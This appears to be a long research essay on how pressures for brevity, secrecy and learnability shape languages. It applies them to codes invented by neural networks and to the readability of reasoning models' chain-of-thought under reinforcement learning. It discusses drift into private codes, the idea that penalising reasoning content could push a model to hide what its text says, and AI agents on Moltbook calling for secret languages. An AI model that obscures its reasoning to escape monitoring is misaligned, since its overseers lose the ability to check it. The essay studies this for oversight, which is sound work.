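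Raviv and colleagues measured structure as the correlation between how much two scenes differed and how much their labels differed. By the end, this correlation was 0.11 higher in the groups of eight than in the groups of four, and the groups of eight had also developed structure faster. The groups of four varied more. Some became highly systematic, while others never developed a system and kept using a separate label for each scene. Both group sizes reached similar accuracy and similar agreement on labels, even though members of the larger groups had spent about half as much time with each partner.

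The main reason seems to have been the variety of labels that players encountered. A player with three partners can remember which names each one uses, but with seven partners this becomes hard, and a pattern is easier to remember than a list. The more the labels for a scene varied in one round, the more structure increased in the next. How often partners had already met made no clear difference once the analysis included this variety.

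The experiment shows that larger groups produce more regular languages. It doesn't show that strangers find these languages easier to read, because no newcomers took part. Other experimenters asked naive readers to interpret labels that groups had developed, and the readers did no better with labels from larger groups. Regular parts probably help a newcomer to learn a language, but someone who sees "wowo-ik" for the first time will understand it no better than any other invented word.

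### What new learners do to a language

The groups in that experiment kept the same members throughout, but real languages also have to pass to people who have never used them. Kirby (2017), in *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure*, calls this process iterated learning, in which each person learns a behaviour by observing someone who learned it the same way.

No learner hears the whole of a language. Suppose a language expresses 100 meanings, ten shapes in each of ten colours, and each learner hears how to say a random half of them. If each meaning has its own unrelated word, the learner has to invent the other 50. After five successive learners, only about three of the original 100 words will be left (100 × 0.5⁵). If the language instead has ten words for shapes and ten for colours, a learner who hears 50 phrases has about a 99% chance of hearing all 20 words. Those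 words are enough to form the missing phrases, so the regular language is much more likely to survive.

Each learner hears only a limited sample of the language, which Kirby calls a bottleneck. In the simulations he surveys, languages that began as random labels became regular as learners passed them on, and this happened with many different learning methods. Up to a point, the languages became regular sooner when each learner heard less. His English example of this regularity is "cyan pentagon", a phrase that few readers have seen but all can understand.

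The easiest language to learn would have one word for everything, but nobody could communicate with it. In *Compression and communication in the cultural evolution of linguistic structure*, Kirby, Tamariz and colleagues (2015) therefore combined pressure for a language to be easy to learn with pressure for it to be useful in communication. Pairs of people learned an artificial language and used it to communicate, and the next pair learned from what they produced. For comparison, other pairs kept using the language with each other and never passed it on. The results, together with those of simulations of rational learners, are set out below.

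| Pressure | Resulting language |
|---|---|
| Learning only | Few words, each with many meanings |
| Communication only, with a fixed partner | A separate label for each meaning |
| Both | Words built from reusable parts |

*How Culture and Biology Interact to Shape Language and the Language Faculty* reports that the fixed pairs' languages worked well for their users. It also reports that a larger replication confirmed that structure grows gradually in chains of learners whose language has to keep meanings distinct.

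By contrast, many of the groups studied by Raviv and colleagues developed reusable parts without any new learners, probably because their task kept adding scenes that nobody had a label for yet. A system that extends beyond the cases its users already know is useful when there are new things to say or new people to talk to, so a pair with a fixed set of topics and no successors has little use for it.

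An outsider would have to learn every label in a fixed pair's language separately, as with a telegraph codebook. This can happen even if the labels are long and neither partner wants privacy. Engineers have since used iterated learning to limit drift in neural networks, and developers create a kind of iterated learning chain when they train a new model on an older model's reasoning text.

### Languages meant to keep people out

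Some groups, such as thieves, beggars and travelling traders, use a vocabulary called a cant to hide what they are saying from others within earshot. In 1567, Thomas Harman published a list of words used by English vagabonds, including *darkmans* for "night" and *lightmans* for "day". The vagabonds still used English grammar with these words.

Neither word saves effort, since each has two syllables where the ordinary word has one. London rhyming slang doesn't save effort either. It replaces "feet" with "plates of meat" and often shortens this to "plates", which is no quicker to say than "feet" and lacks the rhyme that would have given a stranger a clue. Pig Latin adds a syllable to nearly every word, and a listener who doesn't know the rule can't follow it.

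Michael Halliday's essay "Anti-languages" (1976) discusses the speech of Elizabethan vagabonds, the Calcutta underworld and Polish prisoners. Halliday defines an anti-language as the language of a group that sets itself up as an alternative to the society around it. Its speakers mostly keep the grammar of the ordinary language but replace words, especially those for the things that matter most to them. They often have many words for the same thing. Halliday cites a study by Bhaktiprasad Mallik that recorded 41 words for the police and 21 for a bomb in Calcutta.

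An efficient code would have one short word for the police, whom its users mention often, but this secret language has 41. If speakers used all 41 equally, the choice between them would add log₂ 41, or about 5.4 bits, to each mention without telling the listener anything more about the police. The extra words make conversations harder for an eavesdropper to follow, but Halliday thought secrecy was only part of the explanation. Inventive words also let members compete in wit and show that they belong.

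Unlike economy, secrecy also creates pressure to keep replacing words that otherwise work. Once Harman had printed his list, anyone who could read could learn the words on it, so people who relied on not being understood had a reason to invent new ones.

Thurston argued that some communities in New Britain had deliberately made their entire languages harder for their neighbours, a process he called esoterogeny. The features he listed include irregular forms, highly specific words and opaque idioms. Wray and Grace quote the linguist Ann Peters, who described opaque expressions as "a sort of verbal fence" between those who know how to decode them and those who don't.

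A language can also become hard for outsiders without anyone intending it. In Wray and Grace's account, a group's shared assumptions make it hard for outsiders to join, so few adults learn the language. Its irregularities then survive, which makes the language even harder for the next outsider. Because the result would look the same if speakers had intended it, evidence of a motive would have to show them choosing the obscure form more often when outsiders are listening, as users of a cant do. The evidence from Shcherbakova and colleagues also makes it unlikely that small, closed communities in general build up complicated inflection, though their scores don't cover idioms or vocabulary, which could more easily be used to exclude outsiders.

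### What misunderstanding costs

Whether a language stays understandable to outsiders seems to depend largely on what happens when an outsider fails to understand it. On a plantation, a worker who misunderstood an instruction did the wrong job, so phrases that strangers could follow had an advantage even when they were long. Learners also don't pass on irregular forms they can't reproduce. Two people who only talk to each other lose nothing when an overhearer can't follow them. Thieves benefit when a policeman can't follow them, so obscure words can spread among thieves even if they take longer to say.

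Reinforcement learning on answers doesn't reward a model for confusing the people who read its reasoning text. Secret languages are therefore a poor comparison, unless training also penalises the model for what readers find in the text. But reinforcement learning on answers doesn't favour phrases that strangers can understand either, so it lacks the pressure that made Tok Pisin's phrases easy to work out.

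## Codes invented by neural networks trained to communicate

People in communication experiments already know a language, and even those who may type only invented words know what a word is for. Neural networks that start from random parameters have no language, so researchers can use them to see what a reward for being understood produces by itself. They call this work emergent communication.

### The signalling game

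Most of these experiments use a version of a game that the philosopher David Lewis described in 1969. In the version used in *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication* (Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2019), each round has four steps.

1. A program draws one of 1,000 inputs, which stand for things to be named.
2. A speaker network receives the input and outputs symbols from a fixed alphabet, one at a time, until it outputs an end marker or reaches a maximum length.
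3. A listener network receives the symbols but not the input, and gives each of the 1,000 inputs a probability.
4. Training adjusts both networks so that the listener gives the correct input a higher probability.

The symbols mean nothing before training. Suppose that, by chance, the speaker outputs "7, 7, 12" for input 5 and the listener favours input 5 when it receives that message. Training strengthens both habits, and "7, 7, 12" gradually becomes the name of input 5. A pair with different random parameters would develop a different name. People can't read such a code at any stage, whether its messages are long or short, because nothing ever tied its symbols to a human language.

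Some inputs appeared far more often than others, as words do in real text. The most common input appeared in 13% of rounds, a thousand times as often as the rarest. An efficient code would give the common inputs short messages.

### Long messages for common inputs

The alphabet has 40 symbols, one of which marks the end of a message. One possible message consists of the end marker alone, 39 have one symbol before it, and 39² = 1,521 have two. Three symbols, counting the end marker, are therefore enough for any of the 1,000 inputs, and the best possible code averages 2.29 symbols per message.

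The networks' messages averaged 29.4 symbols, out of a maximum of 30. The most common inputs had the longest messages, the reverse of Zipf's law of abbreviation. The listener still identified more than 99% of the inputs in the runs that Chaabouni and colleagues analysed.

Long messages cost the speaker nothing. Training reduced a quantity called the loss, which depended only on the listener's guess:

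loss = −log P(correct input | message)

A message of three symbols and one of thirty have the same loss if they lead to the same guess. The formula has no equivalent of the effort of speaking or a telegraph company's charge.

Long messages also helped the listener, because two messages of 29 symbols can differ in 29 places and two messages of two symbols in only two. To test this, the researchers fed several codes to untrained listeners. The speaker's long messages put these listeners into internal states that were further apart than those produced by the optimal code or by words from human languages, which made the messages easier to tell apart. Untrained speakers showed no preference for length, and their output matched that of Miller's monkey at the typewriter, so the pressure towards long messages seems to have come from the listener.

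The researchers then charged the speaker for each symbol:

loss = −log P(correct input | message) + α × (number of symbols)

With α at 0.5, the average message length fell to 7.2 symbols, and common inputs had shorter messages than rare ones. The length penalty also slowed training, and fewer runs succeeded. In another setting, with an alphabet of 1,000 symbols, the networks could not learn to communicate when α was too high. Kanwal and colleagues found similar results with people in their alien-naming game.

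### What the long messages contained

Rita, Chaabouni and Dupoux (2020), in *LazImpa*, tested which symbols in the long messages mattered by replacing one at a time with a random symbol and checking whether the listener's guess changed. In messages averaging 29.6 symbols, only 3.3 on average affected the guess, and these came at the very end. Without the other symbols, the messages did roughly follow the law of abbreviation.

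The study's title combines the names of two changes to the networks, a "lazy" speaker and an "impatient" listener. The lazy speaker pays for length, but only once the pair communicates well. The charge per symbol is

α = accuracy⁴⁵ / 10

which comes to 0.0009 at 90% accuracy and 0.064 at 99%. The pair can therefore find long messages that work before the charge starts to shorten them. The impatient listener guesses after every symbol instead of waiting for the end, and its loss is the average over all these guesses. A message that identifies the input at its second symbol has a lower loss than one that does so at its thirtieth, so training moves the useful symbols to the front.

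The table gives average message lengths, weighted toward common inputs. Every code uses an alphabet of 40 symbols except English, which uses letters.

| Code | Average length |
|---|---|
| Networks with no charge for length | 29.4 |
| Random typing | 21.3 |
| Networks with a constant charge | 7.2 |
| Lazy speaker and impatient listener | 3.8 |
| The 1,000 most common English words | 3.7 |
| Best possible code | 2.3 |

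Rita and colleagues also tested each change alone. With only the impatient listener, common inputs had shorter messages than rare ones, but average length settled at around 20 symbols. With only the lazy speaker, messages stayed close to the maximum length. The useful symbols were still at the end, so shortening a message made the listener fail, and the drop in accuracy switched the length penalty off again. The constant penalty in the 2019 study could shorten messages by itself because it did not depend on accuracy.

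A length penalty can therefore have very different effects depending on when it applies and where a message carries its information. Even with both changes, 40% of the symbols made no difference to the listener. The short code was no easier for people to read than the long one, because its symbols were just as arbitrary.

### Charging for vocabulary

Networks can reduce the number of different symbols they use as well as the length of their messages. In *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations*, Mordatch and Abbeel (2017) placed simulated agents in a flat world with coloured landmarks. Each agent had a private goal, which might require another agent to go to a landmark or look at it. All the agents shared one reward and could broadcast symbols from a set of 20.

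With three agents, three actions and three landmarks, there are 27 possible instructions. A code with one word for each instruction needs 27 words, while a code with a separate word for each agent, action and landmark needs nine. The reward for reaching goals does not by itself favour the smaller code. OpenAI's *Learning to communicate* (2017), a post about the same work, describes agents that repeated a single symbol with pauses in between, like Morse code. Agents with a large vocabulary tended to use one word for a whole sentence.

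A small cost for each utterance, together with a preference for finishing quickly, got rid of the Morse-like code. To discourage one-word sentences, the researchers added a reward for using symbols that were already popular:

reward for symbol k = log(n_k / (α + n − 1))

Here n_k is the number of times the agents have used symbol k, n is the total number of symbol uses, and α allows for new symbols. The penalty is about 2.3 for a symbol that accounts for a tenth of all use and about 6.9 for one that accounts for a thousandth, so rare symbols tend to disappear. The agents developed separate symbols for actions, landmarks and other agents, and combined them in messages such as "go to" followed by "green". Like speakers of early Tok Pisin, they combined a few words instead of learning many.

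The agents also left out information that was obvious from the situation. In worlds with only one landmark, they developed no symbol for it. An outsider who saw only the messages would not know where the agents were going, but anyone who could see the world would. Mordatch and Abbeel could label the symbols by hand because there were few of them and the agents used them consistently. Outsiders can therefore read some invented codes if they can watch them in use.

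Later experiments support the link between vocabulary and structure, with limits. In *Internal and external pressures on language emergence* (2020), a vocabulary penalty led networks to use 37% fewer symbols and to reuse them more within a message. *From Grunts to Lexicons* (2025) varied the number of symbols available to agents that foraged together under time pressure. Their codes scored between 0.31 and 0.35 with 4, 8 and 16 symbols, and 0.25 with 32, on a measure of structure like the one Raviv and colleagues used with people. The less structured code worked just as well, since the agents' success rate with one another stayed at 97% to 98% for all four vocabulary sizes.

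Community size has a weaker effect on networks than on the people in Raviv and colleagues' experiment. According to Galke and Raviv, larger populations of networks do not produce more systematic codes by default. Networks have enough memory to store unrelated labels for every meaning and every partner, so they have little need for a systematic code. Researchers have had more success making codes systematic by periodically resetting some networks' parameters, which forces those networks to learn the code again.

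### The negotiation bots

These networks were not trained on a human language, so they could not drift away from one. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) at Facebook and Georgia Tech started with English instead. They built bots that bargained over five to seven books, hats and balls. Each bot had a different, private set of values for the items, worth 10 points in total, and both scored zero if they failed to agree.

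The researchers first trained a network to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people. It wrote fluent English but gave in too easily. They then had bots negotiate with each other and used reinforcement learning to reward them for scoring points. When this training updated both bots, their language moved away from English. Lewis's slides, *Deal of No Deal?*, show one bot writing "balls have zero to me to me to me", with many more repetitions, and the other answering "i can i i everything else".

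Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, compared such language to the shorthand of human communities. In an example quoted by Big Think, saying "the" five times might mean five copies of an item. Kahn (2026), in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*, similarly reads "i i can i i i everything else" as a claim to three items, and calls the bots' language efficient. But "i i i" uses three words where English needs only "three", and the bots were rewarded for points, not for using fewer words. Neither the paper nor the slides test whether the repetitions stood for numbers. If they did, the bots' code was both longer and harder to read than English.

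In the summer of 2017, newspapers reported that Facebook had shut the bots down because they had invented their own language. Kahn explains that the researchers wanted bots that could negotiate with people, so they changed the training and carried on. The paper had already described the problem and the solution in June. The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017) corrected the story on 1 August but blamed a software bug. The paper mentions no bug and attributes the change in language to updating both bots.

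The researchers made two changes to keep the language human:

- They updated only one bot and kept its partner fixed as the network that imitated people.
- After every four reinforcement updates, they made one update on the human negotiations.

With these changes, the trained bot stayed close to English. One measure of this is perplexity, which expresses a model's uncertainty about the next word of a human message as a number of equally likely choices. Perplexity was 5.5 for the network that only imitated people and 5.9 after reinforcement learning. Facebook's own account, *Deal or no deal?*, says that most people who negotiated with the bots did not realise they weren't human.

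The fixed partner was still an imperfect substitute for a person. The bot trained by reinforcement learning averaged 7.1 points to the fixed partner's 4.2, but 4.3 to 5.0 against people. Lewis and colleagues found that bots trained this way tended to rephrase the same demand at every turn, which worked better on the fixed partner than on people, who often walked away. The bot's English remained readable, but training had fitted its tactics to the partner it practised with.

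### Kinds of drift and their remedies

Other kinds of drift are harder to notice than the garbled negotiation. Angeliki Lazaridou, Anna Potapenko and Olivier Tieleman set out three in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (2020), which used games about describing images.

| Kind of drift | What changes | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | The text stops being fluent or grammatical | "dog dog the on on" for a dog on a sofa |
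| Semantic | Fluent text no longer has its usual meaning | "A cat on a sofa" for a dog on a sofa |
| Pragmatic | The text is fluent and true, but the pair uses it in a private way | "There is a window" to pick out the dog, when every picture has a window |

A grammar check would catch only the garbled text, and a check on whether each sentence is true would still pass "There is a window". To discover that two agents have given that sentence a private meaning, someone has to show it to an outsider and see which picture the outsider chooses.

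Lazaridou and her colleagues left a pretrained language model unchanged and trained a separate component to choose among the descriptions it proposed. People understood the chosen descriptions better than those from the other methods tested. This approach keeps the grammar intact because every candidate comes from the original model, but it gives less protection against pragmatic drift, since the choice among good English sentences can become a private signal.

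In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019), Jason Lee, Kyunghyun Cho and Douwe Kiela studied a task that more closely resembles reasoning text. One network translated French into English, and a second translated that English into German. Both first learned from human translations. Further training then rewarded them for the quality of the German, so the English mattered only for producing good German, and it drifted from real English.

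One constraint on the English used a language model to favour text that looked like ordinary English. This helps with grammar but doesn't ensure the right meaning, since "a cat on a sofa" is ordinary English even when the French sentence is about a dog. The other constraint required the English to match a picture of the scene, which ties the words to what they describe. Using both constraints worked best.

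Pictures are not available for every task. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (2020), by Yuchen Lu and colleagues, needs neither pictures nor a separate language model. It adapts the chains of learners that Kirby studied:

1. Start with a student network that has learned human language.
2. Copy the student to make a teacher, and train the teacher on the task.
3. Have the teacher produce examples, and train the student to imitate them.
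4. Discard the teacher, copy the improved student, and repeat.

The limited set of examples acts as a bottleneck like Kirby's, favouring regular patterns over the teacher's oddities. In both a signalling game and the translation task, this reduced drift and improved performance. It slows drift but doesn't tie the language to any outside standard, so it can't guarantee that people will still understand the language after many rounds.

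### Agents built from language models

All of these networks were small and learned from narrow data. Experiments with large language models in 2025 and 2026 produced much less private language, mostly because the models were not learning from a shared reward as they talked. The GPT-5.2 pairs that Zeng and colleagues studied, for example, did not learn this way. Vaduguru and colleagues used a reward, but they trained only the speaker and kept its listener fixed, much like the negotiation bot.

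Language models can use an invented language when the task calls for one. In *Shaping Shared Languages* (2025), Tom Kouwenhoven and colleagues had people and language models play a reference game with artificial words. Pairs of people, pairs of models and mixed pairs all developed vocabularies they could use to communicate. The model pairs' vocabularies differed slightly from people's, while the mixed pairs' were closer to the human ones, apparently because one partner was a person.

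A more public case came in early 2026 from Moltbook, a social network on which only AI agents may post. Some agents there appeared to call for private channels or a secret language, and journalists brought up the negotiation bots from 2017. Kahn points out that the agents' parameters were no longer changing. Their posts more likely imitated science fiction, human forum posts and perhaps coverage of those bots. Of three widely shared screenshots, two came from accounts linked to people marketing messaging apps, and the third showed a post that did not exist.

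The Moltbook agents also asked for a secret language in plain English, which doesn't show that they had one. But Batra expects that agents that keep learning by reinforcement while they cooperate could develop communication that people struggle to decipher. Kahn describes reinforcement learning as a tiny part of language model training, but it has a larger role in reasoning models, so the 2017 result may be more relevant to them than to the Moltbook agents.

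### Two networks and one model

In a signalling game, the speaker and listener have separate parameters, and a new message is useless until both have adapted to it. A language model, as Galke and Raviv note, uses the same parameters to read and to write. A training update that makes an odd phrase more likely in reasoning text can therefore also change how the model continues after reading it. This could make private wording easier to establish, since no second network has to adapt. Sharing parameters also removes one source of drift, because there are no longer two networks adjusting to each other's changes.

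The listener in a signalling game sees only the message, so the message must contain every distinction the listener needs. But a reasoning model can still read the original problem when it writes the answer, so its text can leave out anything the problem already states. On easy problems, the text may contribute nothing to the answer. The translation game is an intermediate case, since the second network reads ordinary language but never sees the French.

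A network's starting point may matter even more. In a randomly initialised network, nothing ties a given meaning to one symbol rather than another, so the code it develops is normally unreadable. A pretrained model already has a working language, and reinforcement learning can strengthen only wording that the model sometimes produces. A private code would have to begin as occasional odd English that led to correct answers at least as often as plain English did. The negotiation bots did move from English to a private code, but they had learned English from a few thousand short dialogues about hats, books and balls. A large language model has learned from far more text and has many more ordinary ways to express what a task requires.

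## Which of these pressures act on trained reasoning

Not all of the pressures that shape human language act on reasoning text. Some depend on developers' choices, which vary from model to model.

| Pressure | Among people | In trained reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Effort, time or a tariff | Only if the developer sets a length penalty or a cap |
| Reader | Someone else, who can often object | The model itself, which learned to read from human writing |
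| New learners | Children, adult newcomers, apprentices | Later models trained on an earlier model's text |
| Starting point | A shared language with registers for different uses | The same registers, learned from human text |
| Concealment | Cants that keep outsiders from understanding | Possible if training penalises what the text says |

### What a token costs

Most versions of the reward fit one formula:

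reward = correctness − α × (number of tokens)

Reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer sets α to zero. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) points out that a correct answer then earns the same reward whether it takes 50 tokens or 2,000.

R1-Zero's training had no length penalty, but it did cap the length of each attempt. *DeepSeek-R1* reports a limit of 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 steps and 65,536 for the remaining 2,200. Response length and performance both jumped when the cap rose. A cap penalizes only the attempts that reach it, because an attempt cut off before giving an answer gets no reward. The jump suggests that the old cap had been cutting off reasoning that would have helped.

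DeepSeek-AI interpreted the growing text as the model learning to spend more time on problems. Part of the growth may instead come from the training formula. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) noticed in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that the formula divides each attempt's score by its number of tokens. In the earlier example with 4 right attempts out of 16, each wrong attempt scored about −0.6. That is −0.0006 per token for a 1,000-token attempt and −0.00006 per token for a 10,000-token attempt. Training therefore discourages long wrong attempts less than short ones, and wrong attempts grow. Among right attempts, the division favours short ones. When Liu and colleagues removed the division, along with a second adjustment, wrong answers stopped getting progressively longer.

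Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, think this account of the division is too simple, but they also trace the growth to wrong answers. A negative score makes the tokens of an attempt less probable, including the marker that ends it, so the model tends to keep writing. When they used a different algorithm to train a small model on four problems it consistently failed, its responses still grew longer. Every attempt earned the same negative reward, so the extra text can't have survived because it led to correct answers.

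In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a trillion-parameter model, at first using a formula that did not divide by length, so long correct answers had more influence on training. They observed what they call "length inertia": text kept growing even on problems that the model already solved at the first attempt. In tests on a smaller model, doubling the response window from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens nearly doubled the average response length but barely improved the reward. Dividing by length kept response length flat, whereas Liu and colleagues had blamed it for growth. Both results could be right, because dividing by length favours shorter right answers and longer wrong ones, so its net effect may depend on how often the model succeeds.

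Some of the extra text is useful. In *Beyond What Seems Necessary* (2026), raising the training token budget above 256 brought no clear gain on problems like those in the training set, but accuracy on other kinds of problem kept improving. With a budget of 4,096 tokens, responses grew throughout training. But in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović and Patel (2025) found a "sweet spot" after which further reasoning can make R1's performance worse. They also found that R1 tended to return to formulations of the problem it had already explored.

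Reasoning text also does not always grow when length is not penalized. Models in *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) averaged between 433 and 557 tokens on a mathematics test after reinforcement learning, close to the 466 of the model they started from. Fatemi and colleagues point to earlier studies in which training on mathematics at first made responses shorter, with no length penalty and no loss of accuracy. The most extreme case is in *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), where a standard reward led a model to stop writing out its reasoning almost entirely. A model can therefore drop tokens even without a length penalty, if the steps they spell out do not help. This differs from telegram style, which keeps the message and drops some of its words.

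By 2026 many developers penalized length during training. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) describes several methods. The simplest sets a threshold, such as 4,000 tokens, and subtracts a fixed or rising amount from the reward of anything longer. Others compare the length of each attempt with the rest of its group. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes different length penalties and context windows for different levels of reasoning effort. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a penalty proportional to length and an input that specifies how much effort the model should spend. While the mix of training tasks stayed the same, Beam's median response length varied by at most a third, and by less than 5% in the second half of the run. Larger changes occurred mainly when the mix shifted towards longer tasks.

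These penalties can be severe. *Think Twice* (2026), a report on the model Metis-1.6, describes a rule that gives a correct attempt the full reward if it is no longer than the median correct attempt in its group, and half if it is longer. Suppose all 16 attempts at an easy problem are correct and differ in length. The shorter eight earn 1 and the longer eight earn 0.5. R1-Zero's method then gives each of the longer eight a score of −1, even if its reasoning is flawless. That is lower than the −0.6 for a wrong attempt in the earlier example. A version of the model trained for reasoning with this rule needed a median of 1,122 tokens on a set of hard science questions, about a twelfth of what the released model used, while accuracy rose from 35.9% to 43.9%.

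Penalties like this one apply only to correct answers. *Residual Advantage* (2026) describes a training run in which correct responses stayed under about 4,000 tokens on average, while wrong ones, which carried no length penalty, mostly ran between 9,000 and 12,000. Premise 4 of the argument from shortening is therefore true of many current models, but it was false of R1-Zero, and even in a model with a penalty it may not hold for failed attempts.

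### The model as its own reader

A reasoning text can earn a reward only if the model gives the right answer after reading it. Premise 2 therefore still holds in training, with the model as the listener, much as people are the readers of their own notes.

The model reading the reasoning learned its language in pretraining, the stage before reinforcement learning, when it learned to predict large amounts of mostly human writing. A sentence such as "Let n be the number of apples" already has a dependable effect on what the model writes next, because similar sentences preceded similar continuations in its training data. An invented string has no such effect until training gives it one. Korbak and colleagues call this effect of pretraining a "natural language prior". It keeps the text close to human language even if no person needs to understand it, but only while the model still reads English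 roughly as people do. Reinforcement learning can change how the model reads as well as how it writes, because both depend on the same parameters.

Researchers can measure whether a text also works for other readers by giving it to another model. In *Reasoning that Travels* (2026), one model wrote the reasoning and another received some or all of it. Complete texts often led the second model to the right answer. On competition mathematics, when the second model had to answer immediately, this was largely because the text already contained the answer, which the model could copy without understanding the argument. Partial texts also helped when the second model could continue the reasoning, which is better evidence that it could follow what the first had written.

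*CoT-X* (2025) reports a similar exchange among eight models from the DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 families. Text passed within a family worked better than text passed between families, though both were useful, and R1's text helped Qwen3 models more than Qwen3's text helped R1 models. Models in the same family seem to have some of the advantage of insiders. The paper attributes this to their more compatible formats, and familiarity with a format is a much weaker kind of insider knowledge than a private vocabulary.

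Of the measures in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026), only the continuation test, which checks whether a weaker model can continue a stronger model's partial text, bears on opacity. The others count a shorter text as more legible. That makes sense if the reader's problem is repetition, but it would be badly misleading for the argument from shortening, because "Hyacinth lantern" would score better than the full sentence about the cotton.

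### New learners

Developers now commonly train models on reasoning text from other models. DeepSeek-AI trained several smaller models on reasoning text from R1. For V4, the company trained specialist models in separate domains and then transferred their abilities to a single model, a process called distillation.

Tang and colleagues did a version of this with their own model. They sampled several attempts at each problem, took the shortest correct one and had the model remove any passages it judged redundant. They then trained the original pretrained model on the edited texts, so it inherited from the earlier reinforcement learning only what those examples contained. Choosing the shortest correct attempt also favours brevity even though the reward has no length penalty, so a developer can push a model towards shorter text through the choice of training examples alone.

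In Kirby's simulations, irregular forms disappeared because each learner heard too little to pick them up. A model learning from another model's text sees many more examples. Tang and colleagues used 100,000 to teach models from two other companies. A strange phrase that occurs in one text in a thousand would appear about a hundred times in that set. Since supervised fine-tuning teaches imitation, a common oddity is as likely to survive as a common English word. New learners should lose rare quirks and keep frequent ones, unless someone filters the examples for clarity.

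One of the two students, a Qwen model, scored 78.4 after training on these texts, against 72.6 for the same kind of model trained on 800,000 examples prepared with R1. Tang and colleagues treat such gains as a sign that a novice could learn from the reasoning. The result shows that the text can teach a model from another family. But a student whose parameters are being updated can learn an unfamiliar code from enough examples, as the networks in signalling games do, so its success is weaker evidence that a person could understand the text on first reading.

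### Where the wording starts

Unlike a pidgin or a signalling game, reasoning text starts with nearly every register of written language. Liu and colleagues gave 500 mathematics problems to the pretrained model from which DeepSeek-AI made R1-Zero. Before any reinforcement learning, its answers included "Aha!" and, in one case, "\*awkward silence\* Wait, I'm overthinking." R1-Zero's celebrated "aha moment" was therefore a habit that the pretrained model already had and that training made more frequent.

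The trillion-parameter model in *Ring-Zero* wrote "brain fart" to mark a possible mistake, "wing it" to mark a guess and "nailed it" to mark a good result. Tang and colleagues think this phrasing came from internet forums. The model also divided long solutions into numbered steps with headings, like a textbook, though its instructions asked only for step-by-step reasoning. This writing is easy to follow, but it doesn't seem to be an effect of pressure for economy.

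Human text also contains telegrams, headlines, recipes, lecture notes and hurried messages between programmers. A contributor to *The unintelligibility is ours* finds that reasoning text from before safety training reads rather like illegible personal notes. If a length penalty makes a model terse, the easiest way is probably to make one of these existing registers more likely, since the model can already read and write it. The resulting text should then follow the same rules that make a diary readable to strangers. Sullivan and Koller cite a hypothesis that supports this prediction, that reinforcement learning tends to find the solutions closest to the model it started from. They add that such solutions may not be enough on tasks that the starting model can't solve by any method it already has.

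Penalising a model for the content of its reasoning text can create a pressure for secrecy like the one thieves face, because wording that hides the content then receives more reward than wording that reveals it.

### Predictions that could fail

The comparison is useful only if it rules something out. With a length penalty of α per token and a reward of 1 for a correct answer, leaving out a token pays when

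loss in P(correct answer) < α

Suppose that using 1,000 tokens lowers the reward by a tenth, so that α is 0.0001. Removing "The" from "The total is not a multiple of 3" would hardly change the chance of a correct answer, but removing "not" might greatly reduce it. Five predictions follow from this rule and the comparison above.

1. Under a length penalty, predictable words go first. Articles, obvious subjects and linking verbs should become rarer, while numbers, negatives and technical terms stay. This tests premise 2, that a text shrinks only as far as its reader can restore what is missing. The prediction fails if content words disappear as readily as articles, or if whole steps vanish and the remaining sentences are as full as before. It could also fail because of how the models work. Every token, even an uninformative one, gives a Transformer another pass through its layers, so "the"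 might be worth keeping for the computation it allows.

2. Savings appear in tokens, not letters. A model should replace words that take several tokens, but not clip long words that are already one. This tests premise 1 in the unit that training actually charges for. If the text fills with clipped spellings that save no tokens, the model is more likely to be imitating human shorthand than responding to the penalty.

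3. Without a length cost, sentences do not become terser. This tests premise 4. Total length is the wrong thing to count, since models sometimes drop unhelpful steps even when tokens are free. A fair test compares the wording of similar steps before and after training, for instance by the share of articles or the number of tokens in each step. It also has to exclude tight caps and training examples that someone chose for being short. If sentences still become clipped, the cost in premise 4 is not what clipped them.

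4. Separate training runs diverge in wording. Two copies of one model can train on the same problems and differ only in the random choices made along the way. If the wording is free to drift, each copy should acquire odd habits of its own. If the pressure is economy and the method is omission, both should drop much the same words, because both began with the same expectations about what is predictable. This sets the drift argument against the argument from shortening. There is a complication, which is that two cotton merchants who compiled separate codebooks would also have ended up with different words for the same thing. Divergence therefore counts for drift only where the new wording saves no tokens. The same experiment also tests premise 3 if each copy tries to read the other's text, since each is an outsider to habits that the other acquired alone.

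5. New readers or new learners restore clarity. This tests premise 5, which says that only the model's own understanding affects the reward. If a developer makes the reward depend on other readers as well, private wording should become expensive and plain wording should return. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) describes a suitable design, in which a model trains with several different models as listeners or, for comparison, with three copies of itself. The copies share its habits, so only the different models should pull the wording back. For new learners the prediction is less firm, because they copy frequent oddities along with everything else, and it should hold mainly where a filter or a small sample keeps those oddities out. If the text stays just as strange with unfamiliar readers in the reward, a narrow readership was not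 what made it strange. Even a success would leave some doubt about human readers, since models trained on similar data may share knowledge that people lack.

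## Shortened reasoning: dropped words, abbreviations and mixed languages

What a model drops under a length penalty depends partly on how the developer sets the price. Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, give a wrong answer nothing and take a little off the reward of a correct one:

reward = 1 − α × σ((length − mean) / sd)

The mean and standard deviation (sd) describe the lengths of the model's correct attempts at the same problem. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose correct attempts at a problem average 4,000 tokens with an sd of 1,000, and α is 0.2.

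| Attempt | Reward |
|---|---|
| Correct, 3,000 tokens | 0.946 |
| Correct, 4,000 tokens | 0.900 |
| Correct, 5,000 tokens | 0.854 |
| Wrong, any length | 0 |

A correct answer of any length receives a reward above 0.8, so a wrong answer never scores higher. Near the average length, dropping 100 tokens adds 0.005 to the reward. For a model that is right 90% of the time, leaving out 100 articles such as "the" therefore raises the average reward as long as accuracy stays above about 89.5%.

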